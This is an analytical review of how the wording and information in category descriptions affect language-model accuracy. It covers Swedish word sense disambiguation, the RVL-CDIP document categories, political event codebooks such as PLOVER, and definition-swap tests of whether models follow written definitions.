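Some low scores probably reflect the prompt more than the model. In a 2024 study that Sumanathilaka and colleagues later updated with newer models, DeepSeek R1 scored 88% and GPT-4o mini scored 33%, well below the much weaker Gemma 7B. GPT-4o mini scored 72.7% in Johansson's Swedish study. Sumanathilaka and colleagues do not explain the 33%, but a problem with the answer format seems more likely than ignorance of English words.

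An expert annotator still did better than GPT-4o on 400 items from the main set, scoring 91.25% to the model's 82.5%. Meconi and colleagues classed 25 of the model's 70 mistakes as serious, meaning an expert would be unlikely to make them. In one, GPT-4o took "started" in "started to cross the street" to mean jumping in surprise. Most of the other mistakes involved senses so close that experts may disagree about them. Without the serious mistakes, GPT-4o would have scored 88.75%.

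Models still struggle most with rare senses. Navigli concludes that they tend to fall back on a word's common meanings, and that better prompts reduce this tendency but do not eliminate it. The tendency also appears in translation. On a test built around ambiguous words, GPT-4 translated about 70% of them suitably, and around 60% in some languages.

Definitions might matter most for rare senses, because the model knows least about them beforehand. The Swedish experiment doesn't show whether this is true, because Johansson gives no separate scores for rare senses. The English studies don't show it either, because they always include the definitions.

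None of the language models in these studies is newer than 2025. Even Zhou and colleagues, writing in September 2026, used older open models. Today's leading models are much more capable, so the scores above probably understate what they can do.

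## Is it the wording or the information?

Johansson's definitions differ from the neighbour lists in form and also contain more facts. A model may therefore do better with them because of the phrasing or because of the extra information.

The added facts can be of two kinds. Some are part of a word's ordinary meaning and would be in any good dictionary. Others are annotation conventions, which are the test makers' decisions about what to put in each category. For example, a budget is a plan for income and spending, but the "budget" category in one collection of scanned documents also includes bank checks, which nobody could infer from the word alone. So a description can change in form, in how much of the meaning it gives, and in how much information it gives about the conventions, and a higher score means something different depending on which of these changed.

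Human annotators also rely on conventions that they often don't write down. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook (the written rules for annotators) for sorting statements about European Council summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and plain description. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Independent coders working from the published codebook reached about 0.43. Tai and Li suspect that some of the rules existed only in the first team's training and discussions. A language model is in the same position as the independent coders, or a worse one, since it can't ask anybody what the rules mean.

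### Definitions written from the neighbour lists

Johansson's second experiment changed little besides the form of the descriptions. GPT-4o received the neighbour lists for all the senses of a word and wrote a short Swedish definition and an example sentence for each sense. It did not receive the test passages or the lexicographers' definitions of the test words, but its instructions included lexicographer-style definitions of *rock* as a sample, so its definitions probably resemble dictionary entries. Four of the ten models then chose among these definitions instead of the human ones.

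This makes it possible to split the definition gain in two. The first is accuracy with model-written definitions minus accuracy with neighbour lists, and the second is accuracy with human-written definitions minus accuracy with model-written ones.

| Model | Neighbour lists | Model-written definitions | First part (points) | Second part (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 79.2% | 0.0 | 5.7 |
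| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.8% | 78.8% | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.9% | 76.7% | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.6% | 69.5% | 1.9 | 3.2 |

On average the first part is 3.7 points and the second 3.0, but no single model looks much like the average.

GPT-4o gives the clearest result because it was given definitions it had written itself. They could contain only what was in the lists and what GPT-4o already knew about Swedish, so they added no new information, and its accuracy did not change. All of its 5.7-point gain came with the lexicographers' text. For GPT-4o, the best of these four models, the gain seems to have come from the information and hardly at all from the form.

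Llama 3 70B did exactly as well with GPT-4o's definitions as with the human ones. Those definitions could give Llama new information as well as clearer wording, because GPT-4o is the more capable model and is probably better at Swedish. When GPT-4o turned "break, break open, decant" into a definition, it could add information about opening things that the list didn't contain. For every model except GPT-4o, the first part of the gain, from related words to GPT-4o's definitions, therefore mixes the effect of wording with the effect of added information.

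With the step-by-step prompts, each model reads the neighbour lists and writes its own definitions before it answers, so it doesn't rely on GPT-4o's. Llama 3.1 405B scored 75.8% this way and Llama 3 70B scored 73.7%, gains of 3.0 and 3.8 points over the plain lists. Each gain is roughly half of what the model gained from GPT-4o's definitions, so perhaps the other half came from GPT-4o's knowledge. GPT-4o scored 0.4 points lower with the step-by-step prompts than with the plain lists.

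GPT-4o mini doesn't fit this account. It gained 6.3 points with its own definitions and only 1.9 with GPT-4o's, and its step-by-step score of 73.9% was 1.2 points higher than its score with human definitions. A small model is unlikely to write better definitions than GPT-4o or a lexicographer. But the step-by-step prompt also contains the passage, so the model can fit its definitions to the sentence. It also has to explain its choice before answering. Either difference could help a model that reasons poorly when it answers immediately.

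The uncertainty about Johansson's prompts affects only the first part of the gain, some of which may come from the model explaining its answer. The second part comes from comparing two sets of definitions under the same instructions, so it deserves more weight.

Even so, the second part reflects several differences between the lexicographers' definitions and GPT-4o's. The lexicographers' definitions are probably longer, since Johansson asked GPT-4o for short ones. They are also likely to be more accurate, and they probably reflect the annotators' revisions. Any errors in matching the senses to SALDO would hurt only GPT-4o's definitions, which came from SALDO's links. The paper doesn't include GPT-4o's definitions, so readers cannot check how often it derived the wrong meaning from a list.

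The first part of the gain nearly disappears on Eukalyptus, the larger test set.

| Model | Neighbour lists | Model-written definitions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 81.8% | -3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 82.6% | 82.3% | -0.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.1% | 79.9% | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.6% | 75.6% | 0.0 |

GPT-4o's drop amounts to about 420 more wrong answers across 12,434 instances. It had lost no information, because it could read its own definitions and still knew everything it had known when it wrote them. Perhaps the definitions hurt because each one settles on one interpretation of the list before the model has seen any sentence. A model given the raw list can reconsider what "metal" and "poison" have in common once it has read the passage, whereas a mistaken definition stays the same for every sentence with that word. Eukalyptus also has many infrequent words, for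 which such mistakes are more likely. Running the step-by-step prompt on Eukalyptus might have tested this guess, but Johansson left it out because of the cost. GPT-4o defines each sense once, but a step-by-step prompt needs new definitions for every sentence.

Rewriting a list as a definition helped three models on 37 common words, partly because the definitions added knowledge from GPT-4o. It had almost no effect on a test nine times as large. This is weak evidence that the wording itself produces the gain.

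### Three descriptions of sixteen kinds of document

A much larger experiment separates meaning from annotation convention. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examines a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages, mostly from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. A system has to sort the pages into 16 categories such as letter, memo, invoice and budget. The benchmark's creators never published definitions of these categories. Larson and Leach wrote their own after reading 1,000 pages from each category, and revised them over roughly two years while students checked all 400,000 labels.

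Without definitions, evaluators had to rely on the category names. In *Zero-Shot Prompting and Few-Shot Fine-Tuning*, Scius-Bertrand, Jungo and colleagues (2024) gave models the 16 names and tried three wordings of the instructions around them. GPT-3.5 classified 27, 28 and 29 of the 48 test pages correctly with the three wordings (56.2% to 60.4%), and differences of one or two pages are too small to show which wording is better.

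Larson and Leach kept the instructions the same and changed only the descriptions of the categories. The first prompt has the names alone. The second adds generic dictionary definitions, written without reference to the collection, and the third adds definitions based on what the collection contains. The entries for "budget" show the difference:

| Prompt | Entry for "budget" |
|---|---|
| Name only | "budget" |
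| Generic definition | "an estimate, often itemized, of expected income and expense" for a future period |
| Dataset-specific definition | "various budget documents such as expense, spending, sales, cash, and accounting reports", forecasts, requests for campaign contributions, and "checks and check stubs" |

Four open models classified the 38,377 test pages on which software had found readable text. They received only this text, not the page image.

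| Model | Names only | Generic definitions | Dataset-specific definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6% | 67.8% | 73.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.6% | 64.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.3% | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0% | 55.1% | 54.6% |

Llama 4 Maverick gained 6.2 points from the dataset-specific definitions and gpt-oss-20b gained 6.0. The generic definitions added only 0.2 points for each model, and the margins of error rule out a gain of more than half a point. Larson and Leach describe the two sets as comparable in length and detail, so the improvement in these two models came from the content of the dataset-specific definitions rather than from adding a definition of any kind.

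The form of the two entries also suggests that the information matters more than the wording. The generic entry for "budget" is a dictionary definition, while the dataset-specific one is mostly a string of document types, much closer to one of Johansson's neighbour lists. If models did better with definitions because of their form, the generic entry should have had the advantage, but it didn't, so lists can work well when they contain the right items.

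However, the generic definitions are a flawed control because they can mislead a model about what a category contains. The definition of "budget" describes a forecast, but many pages in that category record money already spent. A model that followed the definition closely would put accounting reports and checks in other categories. An overall gain of 0.2 points could therefore combine larger gains in some categories with losses in others.

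The page-level counts fit this explanation. Compared with names alone, the generic definitions corrected 1,207 of Llama 4 Maverick's wrong answers and made 1,147 correct ones wrong. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 1,534 and 1,470. Some answers would change after any edit to a prompt, but the generic definitions clearly had an effect. Larson and Leach don't give each category's accuracy under each prompt, so we can't tell whether accuracy fell for "budget".

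In another test, the models classified 2,909 documents that belong to none of the 16 categories, such as court filings and sheet music, with "none of the above" as an extra option. All four models rejected the most documents with generic definitions. The rejection rate for gpt-oss-20b was 37.2% with names, 52.4% with dataset-specific definitions and 59.0% with generic ones. Narrow definitions seem to make models stricter about what belongs in a category. Larson and Leach did not measure how often the models rejected documents that did belong, so it is unknown whether the models also judge better.

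The descriptions helped the other two models less. Qwen 3 32B gained 1.3 points with dataset-specific definitions and lost 3.7 with generic ones, a difference of 5.0 points. Mistral 7B lost 2.4 points with dataset-specific definitions and 1.9 with generic ones.

Mistral classified worse with dataset-specific definitions, and badly formatted replies don't explain that loss. Larson and Leach count an unreadable reply as an error, so such replies could have lowered Mistral's scores. Smaller models can produce many of them. When Scius-Bertrand and colleagues tested Mixtral 8x7B with names alone, 56.2% of its answers were invalid. But when Larson and Leach repeated the comparison without the 2,771 pages on which Mistral had given an unreadable reply to at least one prompt, its loss with dataset-specific definitions grew from 2.4 to 2.9 points.

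Some errors would occur with any description. Both sets of definitions describe the handwritten category as "handwritten documents", which is of little use to a model that receives only extracted text. Jev 1.13, a model designed to choose among given options, recognised 3% of the handwritten pages from their text and 49% from their images.

### Does the gain come from annotation conventions?

Larson and Leach interpret the 6-point gains as a measure of how much of the task consists of conventions specific to the collection. Their main evidence comes from a second test set of newer documents, taken from a public archive and web searches. If the dataset-specific definitions explained what budgets and letters are in general, they should also improve accuracy on these documents.

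| Model | Names only | Generic definitions | Dataset-specific definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.8% | 86.4% | 88.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84.3% | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 85.4% | 81.8% | 81.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% | 68.3% | 76.4% |

On these 1,001 documents, the dataset-specific definitions raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 0.5 points and lowered the other three models' scores. Qwen 3 32B's score fell by 3.8 points, as 49 of its answers went from right to wrong and 11 went from wrong to right. This drop is the only one of the four changes that is clearly more than chance.

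Neither the small size of the set nor the already high scores are enough to explain the missing gain, because a gain proportional to the one on the main set would probably have shown up. On the main set, the dataset-specific definitions removed 19.1% of Llama 4 Maverick's errors. Removing the same share of its errors here would have added about 2.3 points, but the upper end of the 95% interval for the actual change is 1.8. For gpt-oss-20b, the same calculation gives an expected gain of 2.7 points, and the upper end of the interval is 0.15.

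The reason it didn't is less clear than Larson and Leach suggest. In their statistical appendix, they write as if the newer documents did not follow the collection's conventions, but elsewhere they say they labelled these documents by the same criteria and included only unambiguous examples. The set also covers only 12 of the 16 categories. Presentations are among those missing, so the surprising rule that press releases count as presentations could not help.

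The conventions therefore still applied, but few classifications depended on them. A model can recognise an ordinary budget without a rule about checks, and may need only the name. That would also explain why the generic definitions lowered all four scores, because a definition is more likely to mislead than to help when the name is already clear.

The comparison between the two kinds of definition is better evidence for Larson and Leach's reading than the failure to transfer. That failure could also be explained if any good definition helps with borderline documents and the newer set has none. But the main set has plenty of borderline pages, and the generic definitions did not help there either.

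The way Larson and Leach wrote their criteria also supports them. Checks appeared under both "budget" and "invoice", and the meanings of those words don't settle where checks belong. Larson and Leach based their rule only on the collection. They found that checks made up 8.8% of the budget pages and 3.8% of the invoice pages they had reviewed, and assigned them to "budget".

Other dataset-specific definitions in the same prompt describe ordinary clues that a model can find in a page's text. For example, letters often open with "Dear", memos often have "TO" and "FROM" headings, and folders usually have little text. The generic definition of a letter includes that it usually travels by mail, but this may not be clear from the text. Part of the 6-point gain may therefore come from more usable descriptions of ordinary documents. Testing a prompt that kept the visible clues but dropped the rules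 about checks and press releases would show how large that part is, but Larson and Leach did not do this.

The size of the gain also depends on which pages are in the test. Larson and Leach report separate scores for the pages without a near-copy in the benchmark's training data. The gain on these pages was only 4.0 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 4.1 for gpt-oss-20b. By subtraction, it must have been between 9 and 10 points on the pages with a near-copy. The language models were not trained on that data, so they could not have learned the answers from the copies. But many of the pages with a near-copy are standard forms filled in with different details. If one line in a definition settles where a certain form belongs, it can correct every copy of that form, so the line adds more to the score on a collection full of repeated forms than on a varied one.

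Correcting the labels had the opposite effect. About 10.5% of the labels in the collection break Larson and Leach's criteria. After they corrected the wrong labels in the test set and removed the pages they could not correct, Llama 4 Maverick's gain rose to 7.1 points and gpt-oss-20b's to 6.5. This is evidence against the suspicion that the definitions mainly help models reproduce the original labelling mistakes. The evidence is a little circular, however, because the corrected labels and the definitions come from the same people.

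The definitions in the prompt do not fully match the final published criteria. The prompt puts quotations and estimates under "invoice", while the criteria put them under "budget". A prompt that matched the criteria might have improved accuracy slightly more on the corrected labels.

I think Larson and Leach are right that conventions explain much of the gain, but the 6-point figure also reflects some ordinary description and depends on how often certain forms appear in the collection.

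### Back to the Swedish definitions

In the Swedish experiment, the lexicographers' definitions resemble the dataset-specific ones because they are tied to the labelling, and GPT-4o's resemble the generic ones. The definitions tied to the labelling beat the others by 3.0 points on average in Swedish and by 4.1 on the scanned documents. The tasks and models are so different that the similarity of these figures is partly luck, but it is plausible that some of Johansson's gain also comes from the annotators' conventions.

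Conventions might matter less in Swedish, because the senses of a word usually differ in ways any speaker would recognise. Two lexicographers working independently would probably both separate opening a door from opening a shop, but they might well disagree about opening a letter, a debate or a bank account.

Another way to separate wording from information is to keep the wording fixed and vary how much of it the model gets. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) builds definitions of hate speech from standard blocks of text. One block states that the target is a group or an individual, another lists attributes such as race and religion, and another adds that hate speech can be implicit and use irony or stereotypes. The wording of each block never changes, so two definitions differ only in the points they cover.

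Melis and colleagues tested these definitions on three small and medium-sized models and three datasets. More detail sometimes made a model miss fewer hateful posts and sometimes reduced its false alarms, but the effect was not consistent across models or datasets. The detailed definitions helped with cases that need fine distinctions, such as implicit hate. So adding information without changing the style does not reliably raise a score, and it is most useful when it concerns a distinction the model would otherwise get wrong.

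Who writes a definition also seems to matter less than what information the writer has. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, a 2026 study of codebook revision, had language models rewrite codebooks with expert input on selected points. Models annotated better with these codebooks than with one that experts had revised for months. GPT-4o had no such help in the Swedish experiment, and its definitions might have been as useful as the lexicographers' if it had been given the annotators' decisions.

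Cutting the lexicographers' definitions down to a few words would separate the effect of wording from that of information more directly, but this experiment is missing. The first sense of *öppna* might become "door, lock, barrier, let in" and the second "shop, public, business, begin". If models scored about as well with these lists as with the full definitions, the gain would come from the information; if their scores fell back to the level of the SALDO lists, it would come from the phrasing. To separate meaning from convention, an evaluator could add definitions from a Swedish dictionary whose editors had never worked on the test.

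Both experiments would still measure only whether the answers improve, and a model can answer correctly without following the definition. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out that the model may instead rely on what it already associates with the category's name, or on patterns in the worked examples.

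## Category names against codebook definitions, and whether models follow the definitions

In most classification tasks outside word sense disambiguation, the simpler description of an option is a category name such as "protest" or "riot", and many evaluators give a model only the name. Adding the codebook's definitions often raises scores. To test whether models apply those definitions, researchers have attached them to the wrong names and checked whether the model follows the name or the definition.

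### Fifteen kinds of political event

Political scientists use PLOVER, a coding scheme with 15 main categories, to turn news reports into records of who did what to whom. The category names are ordinary words such as "aid", "threaten" and "protest", but the rules for applying them are less obvious. In one report, an Algerian human rights activist's hunger strike against abuses by the security forces counts as a protest. Only announcing the strike would have counted as a threat, and ending it after negotiations would have counted as yielding.

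He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, gave four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a text with two marked parties, and asked what the one had done to the other. They used three prompts:

- the 15 category names alone;
- the names with short definitions, plus the broad group to which each category belongs (verbal or material, cooperation or conflict);
- all of this with worked examples and rules for categories that are easy to confuse, such as that promised aid counts as "agree" and that peacekeepers count as "aid", not "mobilize".

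The scores are macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores of all the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. F1 combines precision and recall. If annotators label 80 reports as protests, and a model labels 50, of which 40 are among the annotators' 80, the model's precision is 40 out of 50, or 0.8, and its recall is 40 out of 80, or 0.5. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, here 0.62, and it is low whenever either of them is low.

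| Model | Names only | Short definitions | Examples and rules added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.520 | 0.636 | 0.718 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.504 | 0.579 | 0.610 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.409 | 0.555 | 0.617 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.395 | 0.526 | 0.587 |
| Mean | 0.457 | 0.574 | 0.633 |

The short definitions helped every model by clearly more than chance would explain. The examples and rules added less, and for Qwen the extra gain of 0.031 is only just distinguishable from zero. Because that prompt added several things at once, it is unclear which of them helped.

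Most of the improvement came in the finer distinctions. When He and colleagues grouped the same answers into cooperation and conflict, the mean score rose only from 0.893 with category names to 0.914 with the longest prompt. With four groups, which also separate words from deeds, it rose from 0.597 to 0.808. The models could identify hostile acts using the names alone, but they needed the codebook to classify an announced hunger strike as a threat and an actual one as a protest.

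These models still did not make good use of much of the codebook. For an older system, researchers turned the PLOVER rules into hand-written test sentences and a decision tree, and it scored 0.824 on the same benchmark.

### The same codebook in reverse order

He and colleagues then reversed the order of the codebook entries on a subset of 312 texts, without changing their wording. This changed 21.2% of the answers with the longest prompt and 25.5% with short definitions. Accuracy with the longest prompt rose only slightly, from 61.9% to 62.5%.

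That is about 66 changed answers per model for a net gain of about two correct ones, so the corrections and new mistakes almost cancelled out. Random variation probably did not cause the changes, because the models always picked the most probable next word. The order barely affects the overall score here, but it matters to a political scientist who uses the individual labels as data, since about a fifth of them depend on this arbitrary choice.

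If a rearrangement that adds no information changes a fifth of the answers, then many of the answers that change when definitions are added may change for reasons unrelated to the definitions' content. The rise in the mean score is better evidence that the content matters, because arbitrary changes should mostly cancel out, as they did with the rearrangement.

### Large gains on one codebook and none on another

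The benefit depends heavily on the codebook. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) prepared three political datasets and the codebooks used to label them. CCC contains news reports of protests in the United States, BFRS contains reports of political violence in Pakistan, and Manifesto contains sentences from party programmes.

Halterman and Keith argue that a category's name cannot replace its definition, because different projects use the same name for different things. CCC counts rallies in support of a person or an issue, while the CAMEO scheme, from which PLOVER derives, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category. BFRS defines a "riot" as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent, but adds a condition that a reader would not guess from the name, which is that neither side may be a state force. When an angry mob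 beat up police officers who had raided a gambling den, the event was coded under BFRS as a "violent political demonstration", although the mob's grievance was hardly political.

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, by Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, reports weighted F1 with and without the codebook for all three datasets. Weighted F1 counts each category in proportion to its number of texts, so the scores are not comparable with the macro-F1 scores above. The codebook prompt includes the category names as well as the definitions, clarifications and any examples in the codebook.

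| Model | Dataset | Names only | Codebook | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | BFRS | 0.449 | 0.548 | +0.099 |
| Mistral 7B | CCC | 0.665 | 0.658 | -0.007 |
| Mistral 7B | Manifesto | 0.394 | 0.404 | +0.010 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | BFRS | 0.591 | 0.704 | +0.113 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | CCC | 0.664 | 0.652 | -0.012 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Manifesto | 0.443 | 0.485 | +0.042 |

The comparison in the Manifesto rows is slightly unfair because the codebook prompt listed only the 30 entries most similar to the sentence, while the other prompt listed all 49 names. With all 49 entries in the codebook prompt, the change was -0.007 for Mistral and +0.029 for Llama.

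Both models gained about 0.1 on BFRS, where many labels depend on rules such as the one about state forces. Neither gained on CCC, even though a score of about 0.66 left plenty of room for improvement. About 87% of the CCC texts in the development data are labelled either "protest" or "rally", so the score depends almost entirely on telling these two apart. Perhaps the CCC definitions don't separate them clearly, or the annotators didn't distinguish the two consistently. Mishra and colleagues found 40 CCC training texts that appear more than once with conflicting labels, compared with five in BFRS, which has more than four times as many training texts.

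Weighted F1 could also hide a gain in rare categories. With the codebook, Mistral's macro-F1 on CCC was 0.437, far below its weighted score, so it did badly on some of the smaller categories. The paper gives no macro-F1 for names alone, so we can't tell whether the definitions improved or worsened its performance on them.

Labelled examples helped the models much more on BFRS than the codebook did. When Mistral received the 20 most similar training texts with their labels, and no definitions, it scored 0.778. Taking the most common label among those 20 texts, without any language model, gave 0.760. The examples therefore contained much about the annotators' decisions that Mistral did not get from the written rules, either because the rules leave it out or because Mistral applied them badly.

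### Longer names, definitions and boundary rules

Making a category name longer has little effect if the extra words add no information. In *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024) tested models on whether a text supports or opposes a claim. Extending "agree" to "agree with the claim" changed performance little on average, but replacing the word with a synonym often changed it a lot. On one set of news headlines, Llama 3 8B's macro-F1 ranged from 0.387 to 0.740, depending on which words stood for support, opposition and neutrality.

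Li and colleagues also tried explaining each label in a sentence, with mixed results. With the labels "pro", "con" and "neutral", which were the worst for Llama 3, the explanations raised its score from 0.388 to 0.560. With the worst labels for Flan-T5, they lowered its score from 0.487 to 0.378. A definition can therefore recover some of the score lost to a badly chosen name, but choosing a better name raised scores more.

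Two other studies used BANKING77, a set of customer questions to a bank in 77 closely related categories. Walshe, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration*, asked Mistral 7B whether a text belonged to a given category. On BANKING77 and three other datasets, adding a description of about 50 words to the category name raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points. But when they put all 77 descriptions into one prompt and asked the model to choose, macro-F1 was 0.04, compared with 0.68 when it considered one category at a time. Walshe and colleagues attribute the low score to the length of the prompt, which is plausible, but they report no test with all 77 names and no descriptions.

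Newer small models can handle such a list. In *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two of them definitions for all 77 categories at once. Their own method first uses a search program to narrow the list to 15 candidates, then gives the model those definitions, either alone or with up to five rules for separating similar categories.

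| Model | 77 names | 77 names with definitions | 15 candidates with definitions | Rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 68.8% | 73.0% | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 61.2% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 73.4% |

Definitions added 4 to 5 points for both models, and the rules mainly helped the weaker one. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the rules and the candidates' definitions from the category names and a description of the task. It saw no labelled texts, so these gains can't come from the annotators' conventions, except where a convention is obvious from the names. GPT-4o similarly wrote the Swedish definitions for weaker models, and in both cases the weaker models probably benefited from the stronger model's knowledge.

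GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote keywords for each category, similar to Johansson's neighbour lists. Wu and colleagues used these keywords only to find candidates, not in the prompt, so their study does not compare keywords with definitions either.

### How the swap test works

A model that scores higher with definitions has gained something from the added text, but on most items the name and the definition point to the same answer. The swap test, which Halterman and Keith proposed as one of several checks on whether models follow a codebook, makes them point to different answers. It can be illustrated with three of the PLOVER categories, with the definitions shortened:

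| Definition | Original name | Name after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of force or other serious harm | threaten | aid |
| Demonstrates, marches or goes on strike | protest | threaten |
| Gives money, goods or other material help | aid | protest |

1. The evaluator moves every definition to another category's name and leaves its wording alone.
2. The model receives the altered codebook and a text, such as "North Korea threatened to shell the Christmas tree".
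3. The text fits the definition about warning of force, which now belongs to "aid". A model that follows the definitions should answer "aid".
4. A model that goes by the familiar meaning of the names will answer "threaten".
5. If the model answers "protest", it has followed neither.

He and colleagues used this sentence in their own swap test, with all 15 categories. Their test also gave the definition of a threat the name "aid", and a model given relevant extracts from the codebook answered "threaten".

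Mishra and colleagues ran the test with ten rearrangements of each codebook and 1,000 texts per dataset. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B. The last column is the share of answers that would match the definition if the model picked a category at random.

| Dataset | Original name | Definition | Neither | Invalid answer | Definition, by blind choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 55.8% | 10.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% | 12.5% |
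| BFRS | 20.9% | 12.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Manifesto | 30.3% | 3.2% | 57.9% | 8.6% | 2.0% |

Mistral chose the name that went with the definition slightly less often than chance on CCC, and only slightly more often than chance on the other two datasets. These results show little sign that the model was following the definitions.

Mistral did not ignore the definitions, though. With names alone, its weighted F1 on BFRS was about 0.45, but after the swap only 21% of its answers matched the original name. That share should have stayed much higher if the definitions had made no difference. Evidently they made the model less likely to use the familiar meaning but did not get it to use the new one, and two thirds of its answers matched neither.

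Llama 3.3 70B, tested with one rearrangement and 200 texts per dataset, followed the definition in 24.5% of cases on both CCC and BFRS, and never on Manifesto. On CCC and BFRS, it chose the original name about twice as often as it followed the definition. On Manifesto, it chose the original name in half of cases.

### Training and labelled examples

Further training on labelled texts made the models follow the original category names more closely. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset separately, and scores with the normal codebook improved in all six cases. In the swap test, the share of answers matching the original name also rose in all six, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. The share matching the definition fell by 3 to 4 points on CCC and rose reliably only for Llama on Manifesto, by 2 points.

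This is to be expected, since every training text used the original pairing. But it matters to anyone who trains a model on old annotations and later revises the codebook, because the model may keep applying the old rules, and its good score on the old test set would not reveal the problem.

Labelled examples in the prompt can change this behaviour. When every definition had a new name but the examples kept the old ones, Mistral's weighted F1, scored against the new names, was between 0.02 and 0.03. When the examples also had the new names, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. Mistral could therefore use a familiar name in an unfamiliar sense when the examples used it that way, but a written definition alone was not enough.

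### Is the swap test a fair test?

A person who found "aid" defined as a threat of force in a codebook might well suspect a printing error and keep using the word's normal meaning. A model that also uses the normal meaning in this case may still follow a sensible definition faithfully. Neither He and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues gave the swapped codebooks to human coders, so there is no human score for comparison.

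He and colleagues point out a more specific weakness in their version of the test, which changed only the headings of the entries. The instructions above the entries still said, for example, that a protest to make a request counts as "protest", and some definitions still mentioned other categories by their original names. The prompt therefore contradicted itself, so the very low scores (a weighted F1 of 0.105 with short definitions and 0.081 with the longest prompt) can't be attributed to the influence of familiar names alone.

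Models may behave differently when the conflict is milder. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, found that models detecting toxic comments did follow definitions that were misaligned with the task, and were just as confident as with suitable ones. Perhaps it is easier for a model to accept an unusual boundary for "toxic" than to call a threat "aid". Most real codebooks require only the first, so the swap test probably underestimates how far models follow ordinary definitions. However, in the same study, adding information to the prompt fixed only 34.8% of the errors that models had made without it.

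### A study that seems to find the opposite

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, also swapped definitions, trying every possible rearrangement on four datasets. They concluded that models generally prioritize the definitions in the prompt. The table gives the results for e-SNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and for HateXplain, in which it classifies posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 means perfect agreement with the correct labels and 0 means no better than chance.

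| Model | e-SNLI, normal | e-SNLI, swapped | HateXplain, normal | HateXplain, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Phi-3 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The meaning of these figures depends on which labels counted as correct in the swapped runs. GPT-4's 0.74 would mean that it nearly always followed the definitions if the correct label moved with its definition, but that it nearly always ignored them if the original label stayed correct.

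Mohammadi and colleagues never say whether they scored answers against the original labels or against labels that moved with the definitions, but the original labels are much more likely. In their opening example, the correct label is "neutral", and Llama 3 chooses whichever label has the definition of "neutral" attached. When that is a different label, they call the answer a misclassification, which makes sense only if "neutral" is still correct. They also treat a drop in score as a sign that models rely on the definitions. If the correct labels had moved with the definitions, a drop would be a sign that models did not rely on them.

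With three equally common categories, there are five wrong ways to assign the definitions, and a model that always followed the definitions would score about -0.2 on average across them. GPT-4 fell only from 0.83 to 0.74 on e-SNLI, so it can have followed the swapped definitions on no more than about a tenth of the items. The e-SNLI results therefore support Mishra and colleagues and contradict the conclusion that definitions take priority.

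The results for HateXplain are less clear. GPT-4's drop in score is compatible with following the definitions on up to 30% of the posts, and Phi-3's with following them on about half. But a model that was merely confused would also score lower, and this measure can't distinguish it from one that followed the swapped definitions. Counting the answers separately, as Mishra and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

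GPT-4 responded differently to plainly false definitions, such as one that described a contradiction as a case in which the second sentence must be true. On e-SNLI, it declined to answer. It had evidently processed the definitions and detected the conflict, so a model that keeps to the familiar meaning of a category name may still have processed the codebook's definition.

Mohammadi and colleagues also compared prompts with and without correct definitions. On e-SNLI, the definitions lowered the scores of all four models, from 0.86 to 0.80 for GPT-4 and from 0.57 to 0.32 for Mistral. These definitions added almost nothing to the category names. "Entailment", for example, was defined as the case in which "the premise entails the hypothesis". On HateXplain, where the definitions explain how hate speech differs from merely offensive language, all four models improved, by 0.03 to 0.11. This fits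 the results for BFRS and CCC, where definitions also helped when they added information to the name.

### Options without names

Johansson's Swedish test used numbered options. A number has no familiar meaning that could conflict with the description, so swapping the definitions between numbers would only change the order of the list. Meconi and colleagues did something close to this in English when they shuffled WordNet's definitions, and GPT-4o's score fell by only one point.

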